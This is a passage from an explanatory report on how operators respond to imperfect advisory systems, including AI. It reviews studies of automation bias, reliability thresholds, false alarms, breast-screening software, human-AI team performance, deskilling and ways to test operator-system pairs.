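The physicians still rated the explanations useful, giving them 3.2 out of 4 on average. Their ratings for each kind of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. A hospital that asks its staff whether explanations help them catch errors may therefore get a misleading answer.

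### Why some people catch errors that others miss

The physicians in London had several advantages over the nursing students, since they were specialists, faced no time pressure, and judged the patient first. The researchers had also told them that tests of the system had so far used only past patient records, which gave them a reason to be wary. Festor and colleagues concede that their extreme definition of an unsafe dose may have inflated the stopping rate.

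Size alone cannot explain the difference, since the nursing students did worst when the algorithm was most wrong. Whether the advice looks wrong by itself matters more. An intensive care physician knows the normal range of a drug and can reject a dose far outside it at a glance. But any percentage from 0 to 100 is plausible as a patient's risk of an emergency, so the only way to find the error is to work through the patient's data. The message about cooling water in the chemical plant is similarly hard to judge by itself, because loss of cooling is a common and plausible fault and nothing in the wording of a wrong diagnosis shows that it is wrong.

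Operators can miss plausible errors even when they have time and training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after statistical adjustment. If accuracy was unaffected in the three cases without errors, it must have fallen by about 28 points in the other three.

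Explanations can make a plausible error harder to catch. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The net effect was a gain of 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would do net harm only if the AI were right less than 44% of the time. They helped by making the students follow the AI more, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the AI's explanations, which were equally persuasive whether its advice was right or wrong.

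Expertise protects people from bad advice to some extent. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that explained its reasoning about skin conditions in plain language. Persuasive explanations made the public more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training but did not disappear. This fits the results from London, since experts can check the advice against their own judgement. They lose that advantage in cases outside their experience, which is also when they most want advice.

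### Doctors who did not learn from their patients

Even operators with no judgement of their own might learn from results and eventually stop following a program whose advice keeps turning out wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 people recruited online who said they worked as doctors. They did not limit the study to doctors in Spain, where the three researchers work.

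The doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The labels were therefore worthless, and the doctors had enough information to discover this.

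Most people did not notice the bad advice. They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

Following the labels made them look correct to a doctor who counted recoveries. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. To find the error, the doctor had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

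In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the right answer was 0. Both groups now recovered equally often, so the overall number of recoveries could not have misled the doctors. But they would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients take the drug and recover, compared with only about 8 of the others, and it is easy to mistake such cases for evidence that a drug works.

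The task was artificial, because the doctors had no medical history or test results to go on. The researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Following the label for the first few patients was sensible. An earlier experiment by the same team, with anonymous internet users and labels not explicitly credited to an AI, produced the same pattern, so the weakness may lie in how people learn from any label. The results are weak evidence that doctors ignore the evidence of real patients to this degree. But advice also shapes the evidence that operators see in real settings. For example, an operator who always starts the standby pump when the program reports a loss of cooling never finds out what would have happened otherwise.

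### How reliable an aid has to be

When people in an experiment perform worse with a poor aid than they would alone, that is evidence that they do not catch all its errors. If they always recognised wrong advice and fell back on their own judgement, the aid would waste their time but do little other harm.

The best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to be worth using comes from the human factors researchers Wickens and Dixon, who compared the results of 16 studies in 2007. Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* summarises their finding as that an aid that is right less than 70% of the time may not be worth using. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* adds, from the same review and an earlier experiment, that people may go on depending on an aid whose reliability is below about 75%, even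 though they would do better to ignore it. Ignorance does not explain this, because Wickens and Dixon included only studies in which people could see all the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis more rigorously in *Separation Management*. They combined 12 studies and put the crossover point at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. That interval is too wide to serve as a standard for buying equipment.

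There is a good reason for the spread. The earlier formula compared the operator's chance of a harmful error with no advice (*u*), after sound advice (*b*) and after wrong advice (*a*). Rearranged, it shows that an aid helps only if the share of its advice that is wrong is below

(*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

With the earlier invented figures of 10%, 5% and 40%, the limit is 5/35, or 14%, so the aid has to be right at least 86% of the time. If the task is harder and unaided operators err 30% of the time, with the other two figures unchanged, the limit rises to 25/35, or 71%, and an aid that is right only 29% of the time is better than none. If operators catch fewer of the aid's errors, *a* goes up and the aid has to be more reliable. A threshold found with students sorting images therefore doesn't show how reliable a plant's diagnostic program needs to be.

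Reliability is also hard to measure when hazards are rare. The hypothetical alarm in the previous section was right 95% of the time, although 98% of its alarms were false. An alarm that never sounded would have been right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues met the same problem with the Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. Its reliability was above their confidence interval when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they did not. They could not identify a clear accuracy criterion for air traffic control and recommended asking controllers which pairs should count.

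Later work has not settled on a threshold either. *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, by Xu, Ma and colleagues, puts it at about 55%, based on a task in which people recognised types of vehicle. An aid that was right 90% of the time made people faster and the work easier, one at 70% still helped, and one at 50% hindered them slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. The aid did not make their answers more accurate overall, so the 55% is mainly a threshold for saving time, and a plant that wants fewer wrong decisions should not rely on it.

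### False alarms and missed hazards

A single figure for reliability also combines false alarms and misses, which affect operators differently. Wickens and Colcombe use "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for assuming all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance because people learn that an alarm often means nothing, while misses reduce reliance because people learn that they have to keep watching.

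Operators can more easily notice a false alarm than a miss, because a false alarm draws their attention to something they can check, while a miss leaves them to find the hazard without a prompt. A designer can usually trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by making the alarm more or less sensitive.

Wickens and Colcombe tested the trade-off between false alarms and misses with student pilots. The pilots kept a drifting cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying the aircraft, while watching a display of nearby traffic. An alert warned them of possible collisions and was right about 75% of the time. In one experiment it made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in every 80 encounters. In the other it was more sensitive and made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The pilots complied less with the more sensitive alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. The researchers concluded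 that designers are somewhat justified in accepting more false alarms.

This seems to contradict the experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley described earlier, in which an aid prone to false alarms hurt performance more than one prone to misses. How often the hazard occurred may partly explain the difference. More than half of the encounters in the cockpit experiments were real conflicts, so 72% of the more sensitive alert's warnings were true, compared with 78% for the other version. The student pilots therefore had little reason to start ignoring the warnings. The cockpit result supports a sensitive alarm for common hazards, but it is much weaker evidence for one when hazards are rare, because nearly all the extra alarms would be false.

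### When checking stops

Noticing an error requires checking, and people check less as they get used to an aid. Schuler and Yang tested 41 university students over 100 short trials. The students steered a drifting circle with a joystick and looked for people in four photographs from a simulated drone, but could see only one task at a time. An aid indicated whether the photographs contained a threat, and the students could trust it or switch displays to check.

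Between the first and last quarters of the trials, the share of the aid's alarms that the students acted on without looking at the photographs rose from 29% to 54%. The share of its silences that they accepted without looking rose from 44% to 65%. At the end, 20 of the 41 students almost never checked when the aid was silent.

The aid was not reliable enough to justify that much trust. It missed 11 of the 32 threats over the whole session, so someone who never checked while it was silent would have missed about a third of them.

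The students may still have behaved sensibly. Steering earned up to 10 points per trial and threat detection up to 5, and switching displays took time away from steering. Their steering scores rose by almost a third over the session, while their detection scores stayed about the same, so under those rules they gained by giving up the checks. An operator with several jobs to do faces a similar choice, but the harm from a missed hazard may far outweigh the time saved. Managers who rely on operators to check the advice therefore have to give them enough time to do so and make sure they are not rewarded for skipping the checks in favor of other duties.

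### A system that gradually gets worse

An advisory system can also lose accuracy without any sign. In the chemical plant, a sensor might drift, or the company might change its raw materials, so the old fault patterns no longer fit. No single piece of advice would look absurd, so the operator would have to notice that mistakes had become more common.

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how far an aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right either 75% or 90% of the time. After at least 60 practice cases, the aid's reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked each of the next 100 answers and pressed a button if they thought the aid had become worse.

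The paper's fitted curves for these reports imply the following chances that a typical participant has pressed the button.

| Drop in reliability | After 20 cases, aid at first 75% reliable | After 20 cases, aid at first 90% reliable | After 100 cases, aid at first 75% reliable | After 100 cases, aid at first 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 5% | 3% | 68% | 55% |
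| 10 points | 14% | 14% | 91% | 94% |

After 20 cases, hardly anyone had reported even the larger drop. After 100 cases most people had, but with the less reliable aid nearly a third would also have reported a decline that had not happened. Tan and colleagues calculate that, after 100 cases, people had an even chance of reporting a drop of 2.5 points in the aid that started at 75%, and of 4.6 points in the one that started at 90%. They suggest that a good early record makes people put the first extra errors down to chance. The lower figure for the 75% aid also partly reflects people's greater readiness to report a decline in that aid when nothing had changed.

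Operators are often reasonable to attribute extra errors to chance. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases on average, and one that has slipped to 85% makes 15. But the better aid will make 15 or more mistakes by chance in about 7% of sets of 100 cases. Over 20 cases, the two aids average two and three mistakes, and even the most vigilant operator couldn't reliably tell them apart.

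The participants also had an easier job than most operators. They knew that the aid might get worse, they could check every answer, and they saw all 100 cases in one sitting. If the diagnostic program in the chemical plant reports five faults a month, its operators will need 20 months to see 100 of them. Those faults will be spread over several shifts, so each operator may see only a few dozen, and some of the true causes may never be found. The operators therefore see too few cases to detect a decline in the program's performance themselves. Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an aid's recent performance, which would require someone to record the program's diagnoses and the actual faults and compare them regularly.

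## Whether operator and advisory system do better together than the operator alone

Operators may overlook some of an advisory system's errors and still do better with it than without it. The third premise is about this joint performance of operator and system. Its defenders often rely on a simple calculation in which two imperfect checkers miss less than one does.

### Two checkers who miss different things

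Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies the calculation to AI assistants in scientific laboratories. The developers of a safety benchmark had concluded that current AI models were unsafe for laboratories because they recognised fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that a researcher who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60% would together miss only

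0.20 × 0.40 = 8%.

On this view, the operator and the advisory system should miss different hazards because they fail for different reasons. People get tired, overlook things while concentrating on a task, and get used to small rule violations, and a language model does none of this. The expected benefit is largest on a night shift. If a tired researcher catches 50% of hazards and the AI catches 70%, multiplying their miss rates gives 15% of hazards missed by both, compared with 50% missed by the researcher alone.

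Multiplying the human's miss rate by the AI's gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent, meaning that the human is no more likely to miss a hazard the AI has missed than any other hazard. The human must also search as carefully as they would without the AI and act on every correct warning.

False alarms make that last condition hard to meet. Suppose the researcher flags a possible hazard on 10% of safe occasions and the AI does so on 20%. If the researcher acts whenever either flags one, and these errors are independent too, the researcher will respond to a false alarm on 28% of safe occasions. To avoid this, the researcher has to judge the AI's warnings, and will sometimes dismiss a correct one.

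Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people defer to an AI, but expects them to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises. Research on breast cancer screening gives reasons to doubt this expectation.

### Cancers that both readers and software miss

In breast screening, a trained reader examines mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas that may show a cancer. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the results in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without CAD. They measured a reader's skill as the share of women with cancer the reader recalled minus the share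 of healthy women recalled.

| Share of cancers caught | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, without the program | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most skilled readers, without the program | 92% | 40% |
| The program alone | 82% | 27% |

The program was weakest on the cancers that readers also found hard. The 44 less skilled readers missed about 25% of the cancers, and the program missed 32%. If their errors were independent, a reader and the program would both miss 8% of the cancers. But multiplying the miss rates separately for the easier and the difficult cancers, and combining the results, gives 14%.

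A reader who missed 14% of cancers would still do much better than one who missed 25%. A program helps less if it tends to miss the same cancers as the reader, but this overlap cannot by itself make the pair do worse than the reader alone, because the reader's findings still stand when the program misses a cancer. The pair does worse only if the program changes how the reader looks or decides.

### When silence changes how people look

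In an invented example, an operator working alone misses 20% of hazards. An advisory system flags 60% of them, and the operator wrongly dismisses 5% of these correct flags. When the system is silent, the operator takes this as reassurance and misses 45% of the remaining hazards instead of 20%. The pair then misses

0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 21%,

which is slightly more than the operator alone. With these figures, the system does net harm once the operator misses more than 42.5% of the hazards it has not flagged.

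The better the system, the less the pair depends on the operator's vigilance. If the system flags 90% of hazards, the pair misses at most 14.5%, even if the operator stops looking whenever there is no flag and so catches nothing the system misses. A similar calculation supports Radpour's night-shift case. A tired researcher who misses half of all hazards alone would miss at most 33.5% with an AI that flags 70%, again assuming that the researcher dismisses 5% of correct flags. The argument that the pair does better than the operator alone is therefore most secure when the system is very good or the unaided operator is poor.

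Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied how readers respond when a program marks nothing. They gave 20 readers from the British trial another 60 cases, including 30 cancers, along with the program's marks. They chose the cases so that the program missed 20 of the cancers, and they did not warn the readers. The readers caught so few cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the program.

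| Cancers | Caught with the program | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that the program marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 that it marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 that it left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

Readers with the program caught only 21% of the cancers it left unmarked. Readers without it caught a larger share, though still fewer than half. These cancers were difficult, but both groups saw the same images, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. The gap remained when the researchers left out six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays.

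The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The readers with the program caught fewer cancers of every kind, even those it had marked correctly, and they wrongly recalled slightly fewer healthy women. They may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which would probably have made the most difference in doubtful cases. The results suggest that the absence of a mark misled readers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

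Readers plausibly learned that a mark meant little and that its absence was reassuring, because the program placed about two marks on an average case and most cases are healthy. This would explain why the absence of marks could mislead them. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too early when they saw no marks. Others may have found something suspicious and then decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it. Readers were told to study the films before looking at the marks, but this was apparently not enough to prevent the problem.

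Similarly, *The message matters*, a review of research on computer prompts in cancer detection, reports that correct prompts reduce the number of missed cancers, but that when the program fails, people miss more cancers than they would without it.

### An average of zero

The British trial found no significant difference, on average, between reading with the program and without it, but Povyakalo and colleagues found that the program had helped some readers and hindered others. With the program, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the 6 most skilled caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones.

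The larger figure comes from only six readers and 15 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The researchers also chose the cutoffs after seeing the data. The six readers were classed as the most skilled because they did well without the program, so some of the fall could reflect good luck in those unaided readings that didn't recur. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little effect, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to the share of cancers they caught.

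Still, the finding matters for a plant planning to give every operator the same system. A diagnostic program might help new operators with common faults but mislead the most experienced operator during a rare one. If the plant counts all errors equally, many small improvements on common faults can hide worse performance on rare ones, where it most depends on its best operators.

### What hundreds of experiments show

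Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. To put experiments with different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, the human or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

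Only the first comparison tests the third premise. The second tests whether it would be better to leave the task to the human or the machine alone. An experiment in the same paper shows how both results can occur at once. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. The AI helped the people, but they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

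When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, the combination did better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

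Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss compared with the better partner disappeared when the 2024 analysis counted only studies from 2022–23. Newer evidence, however, does not suggest that the loss is fading. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, humans with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.35).

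The 2024 analysis found a clear gain when the human was the stronger partner, but in the 2026 analysis, AI raised human performance by a wide margin only when the AI was stronger. An advisory system that is less accurate than an experienced plant operator may therefore add little, although the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

On average, people did better with an advisory system than alone. But the average is a poor guide to any particular plant, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. It also combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, so a gain may mean that people wrote something faster. An experiment with ordinary cases may include none of the rare errors that cause accidents.

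### An experiment in a simulated control room

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested advice in a setting much more like a real plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde factory, and analysed data from 87 of them.

Four groups each had more support than the one before. Group 1 had an ordinary alarm system. Group 2 also had alarm rationalisation, which filters out less important alarms. Group 3 could also read the procedures on a screen instead of on paper. Group 4 also had an AI advisory system that detected the fault early, warned of its possible consequences and listed the steps needed to recover. Comparing groups 3 and 4 shows what the AI added.

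Each person faced three faults. In one, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed, and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to keep the tank's pressure up while a backup slowly started. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off many alarms, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating during the 18 minutes before a colleague could make the repair.

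With the AI, people reacted to the two tank faults and recovered from them significantly faster. They also set off fewer alarms, and when the nitrogen supply failed, they adjusted the pump more accurately and the consequences were less serious. In the alarm flood, however, the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms.

The share of people who failed to control the fault did not differ significantly between groups 3 and 4 in any of the three scenarios. With only 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful reduction. A drop from six failures to three, for example, would not have been statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that advice can save time during simple faults, but it does not show that advice prevents accidents.

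Only filtering the alarms significantly reduced failures during the alarm flood. This was one of about 30 comparisons between groups 1 and 2, so the result could be due to chance. Even so, a plant with alarm floods should probably improve its alarm system before adding advice, since filtering is simpler and requires no diagnosis.

The same project reached conflicting conclusions about situation awareness, or how well operators understand what the plant is doing. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the advice improved performance but might reduce awareness as operators came to depend on it. People who had the AI scored lower on questions asked during the scenarios, although they rated their own awareness about as highly as those without it. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas,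 Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reported greater awareness with the AI in a study of 47 participants on the same simulator. The question remains open, but a plant should not rely on operators' own ratings to settle it.

Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. A support system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%. This is more direct evidence of fewer mistakes, though again from students.

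The control-room experiment compared kinds of support and did not compare right advice with wrong advice, so it gives no estimate of how often wrong advice would cause operators to make a harmful error. A plant also needs that estimate before it can judge the premise.

### The unaided operator changes too

All these comparisons treat the operator's unaided performance as fixed. But an operator who has used a system for a year may perform differently without it than an operator who has never used it.

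*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) brought this problem to wide attention. The study compared colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, done without AI at four centres in Poland before and after the centres started using AI to detect polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it.

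Critics pointed out that the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. The patients may have differed, and the centres were doing more colonoscopies in the second period, so a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill, and attention may return sooner than skill. The study is a reason to measure unaided performance after people have used a system, but it does not establish how much the system reduces it.

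In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose measuring four effects separately. The following invented figures show how the effects are related.

| Operator | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| Has never used the system | 20% |
| Uses it for the first time | 12% |
| Uses it after a year of regular use | 16% |
| Works without it after a year of regular use | 28% |

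The immediate effect is a fall of 8 percentage points, from 20% to 12%. The habituation effect is a rise of 4 points as operators get used to the system. Together they give the global effect, a fall of 4 points compared with never introducing the system. The skilling effect is the difference between the two operators who work without the system, here a rise of 8 points. In other cases, habituation or skilling could be beneficial, because people may learn when to trust the system or learn the task from its advice.

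To decide whether to introduce the system, managers should compare its regular users, who miss 16% of hazards when it is working, with operators who have never had it, who miss 20%. To plan for a breakdown, they should use the 28% that regular users miss when the system is unavailable. With these figures, operators who have the system miss fewer hazards on average than those who have never had it, as long as it is unavailable less than a third of the time. But that calculation assumes that breakdowns and hazards occur independently. If the same power failure stops the system and endangers the plant, operators will be without advice when they most need it.

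Experiments rarely measure such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it. Vaccaro and colleagues also say their 2026 figures do not show what happens to people's skills over time.

### How to test the pair

A silent trial is a good place to start. The system runs on live plant data, and engineers record its advice without showing it to the operators. Later they compare each piece of advice with what the operators did and what the fault turned out to be. This shows how often the system is wrong in that plant, and whether it catches faults that operators miss, without any risk of wrong advice misleading someone. It also records how the operators performed before they used the system.

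Hazards that both the system and the operators missed will not appear in the record unless they are discovered later. The mammography researchers addressed this by including 20 cancers that readers had missed at screening and that appeared before the next round. A plant could look for similar cases in its maintenance reports and accident investigations.

A silent trial cannot show how operators will respond to the advice. To test this, the Ohio State researchers who tested nurses with a misleading algorithm developed Joint Activity Testing, described in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). People work through a range of challenging cases with and without the system. These include cases where the system performs well, where it is mediocre and where it performs badly, and the researchers report the results for each kind separately.

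In an invented test of the chemical plant's diagnostic program, operators make a harmful error in 10% of cases without advice. With good advice they err in 5%, with mediocre advice in 10% and with poor advice in 50%. If the silent trial found that 80% of the program's advice was good, 15% mediocre and 5% poor, the expected error rate is

0.80 × 5% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% = 8%.

The program is therefore worth having. But if the share of poor advice rises to 10% and the share of good advice falls to 75%, operators err in 10.25% of cases and would be slightly better off without it. The average of 8% alone would not have shown how close the program was to doing harm. With the separate figures, the plant can also repeat the calculation when the mix of advice changes.

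Testing the algorithm alone can be misleading. In the Ohio State experiment, the algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses judged easily on their own. Its wrong predictions led the nurses to misjudge those cases too.

Realistic tests of bad advice need many participants. If a third of the advice in a session is wrong, operators will notice and become more careful than they would be at work. If 40 operators instead each see one piece of poor advice among 20 cases, the test yields only 40 responses to poor advice. If half of those responses are harmful errors, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the method is slow and expensive compared with automated tests, and that no test can cover every situation operators will meet. The developers therefore recommend helping operators recognise and recover from unexpected failures, and warn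 against relying on fixes for the failures a test happens to reveal.

Measuring effects over months requires a trial with staggered starts and stops. A simpler design, which randomly shows or hides the advice in each case, can give a badly biased answer. In the example of the four operators, suppose that seeing the advice in half of all cases changed them as much as seeing it in every case. They would miss 16% of hazards with the advice and 28% without it, an apparent benefit of 12 points. Operators who had never used the system would miss 20%, so the true benefit is 4 points.

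Wang and Baiocchi instead assign each person to one of several schedules. Some people always have the system, some never do, some start using it at different dates, and some have it from the beginning and lose it at different dates. New users show the immediate effect, comparing them with long-term users shows habituation, and people who have just lost the system show how unaided performance has changed. The estimates are less precise because the design divides the available people among several groups.

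A single plant with a few crews has too few operators for this. It could still introduce the system to each crew at a different time and switch it off during some simulator exercises every few months. If the crews' unaided results get worse from one exercise to the next, managers can add practice before a real breakdown of the system forces operators to work without it.

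## How the form of the advice changes what its errors do

Designers can present the same analysis to an operator in several forms, and the form affects how easily the operator can find a mistake in it. Suppose the vessel in the chemical plant is heating up because the mixture contains too much of one liquid, B. The operator should cut back the flow of B, but the program attributes the heat to a loss of cooling water. The table shows what an error could look like in six forms of advice.

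| Form of advice | What the operator sees | What it takes to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted data | The cooling-water temperatures in red, the flow of B in plain grey | Read the values without a highlight |
| Diagnosis | "Loss of cooling water" | Read the flow meter on the cooling line |
| Single recommendation | "Start the standby pump" | Work out which fault the pump would cure, then check for that fault |
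| Options with consequences | Three plans with forecast peak temperatures, none of which cuts back B | Think of the missing plan and question the forecasts |
| Critique of the operator's plan | "Cutting back B will not restore cooling" | Compare the objection with the reasons for the plan |
| "I don't know" | No cause, although the data were enough to find one | Diagnose the fault without help |

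The diagnosis is the easiest to refute because one instrument can contradict it. The recommendation depends on the same mistake but does not state it. Starting a pump looks sensible when a vessel is hot, and the extra cooling might slow the temperature rise for a few minutes, which would seem to confirm the advice. With highlighting, every number on the screen is true, so the operator has no false statement to catch and can only notice that the wrong readings stand out.

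A critique comes after the operator has made a plan, so the operator already has reasons to weigh against a mistaken critique. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critiquing systems as programs that take a problem and the user's partial or final solution and return comments on that solution. They can work with limited knowledge, so a program that contains only a vessel's pressure limit can still flag a plan that would exceed it. But if the program doesn't flag a bad plan, the operator may take that as approval. In *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999) found that hospital technologists identifying antibodies in blood made fewer errors with a program's critiques switched on than off.

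Answering "I don't know" is valuable when the program would otherwise have been wrong. The earlier formula for how often an aid can be wrong and still be useful also shows when it should withhold an answer. In that example, operators erred 10% of the time without advice and the limit was 14%, so the program should withhold any diagnosis with more than a 14% chance of being wrong. If the cases that are hard for the program are also hard for operators, so that operators err on 20% of them without advice, the limit rises to 43%.

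When an AI answers "I don't know", the other information on the screen also affects how accurate the operator is. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022), people judged photographs from wildlife cameras with an AI that passed its uncertain cases to them. People were most accurate when they knew that the AI had passed them a case but could not see its guess.

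### An early suggestion and thirty airline pilots

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), 30 airline pilots rerouted flights around bad weather. Ten of them sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools and also saw a route suggested by the computer as soon as the case began.

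The researchers chose one case because the program handled it badly. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that route, compared with three of the ten who could ask the program for suggestions and four of the ten who received a suggestion automatically.

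With ten pilots in each group, chance could explain the difference between one and four. The pilots' comments as they worked are better evidence of how the suggestion influenced them. Nine of the ten who automatically received the suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots, so those who received it did not accept it blindly. Several drew a western route but rejected it solely because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then returned to the computer's route without examining the uncertainty about the storms on either side of it. One of these pilots said afterwards that the western route was better.

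Another case shows the influence of the suggestions more clearly, although every route the pilots chose was reasonable. Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, which passed close to a line of storms. Only two of the ten sketching pilots took that route, and six flew further north. Sketching had made them choose the route one leg at a time. They zoomed in to pick the leg beside the storm, and then began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

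Sketching also led to errors. In a third case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which took about 8 minutes longer and used 3% more fuel, while 19 of the 20 other pilots took the better direction. Three of the sketching pilots never looked at the wind map. Banning suggestions would therefore remove some errors but bring back others.

Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They also warn that pilots may fixate on the displayed routes and overlook a better one. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported results from 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers. An early suggestion affected both how people assessed the situation and which plan they chose. This weakens the second premise, that operators can recognise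 bad advice, because the advice has already shaped the judgement they would use to check it.

A plant could withhold a recommendation until the operator has entered a diagnosis, much as the physicians in London chose a dose before they saw the AI's. But operators would then get no help while making the diagnosis, which may be when they need it most.

### Support before the emergency

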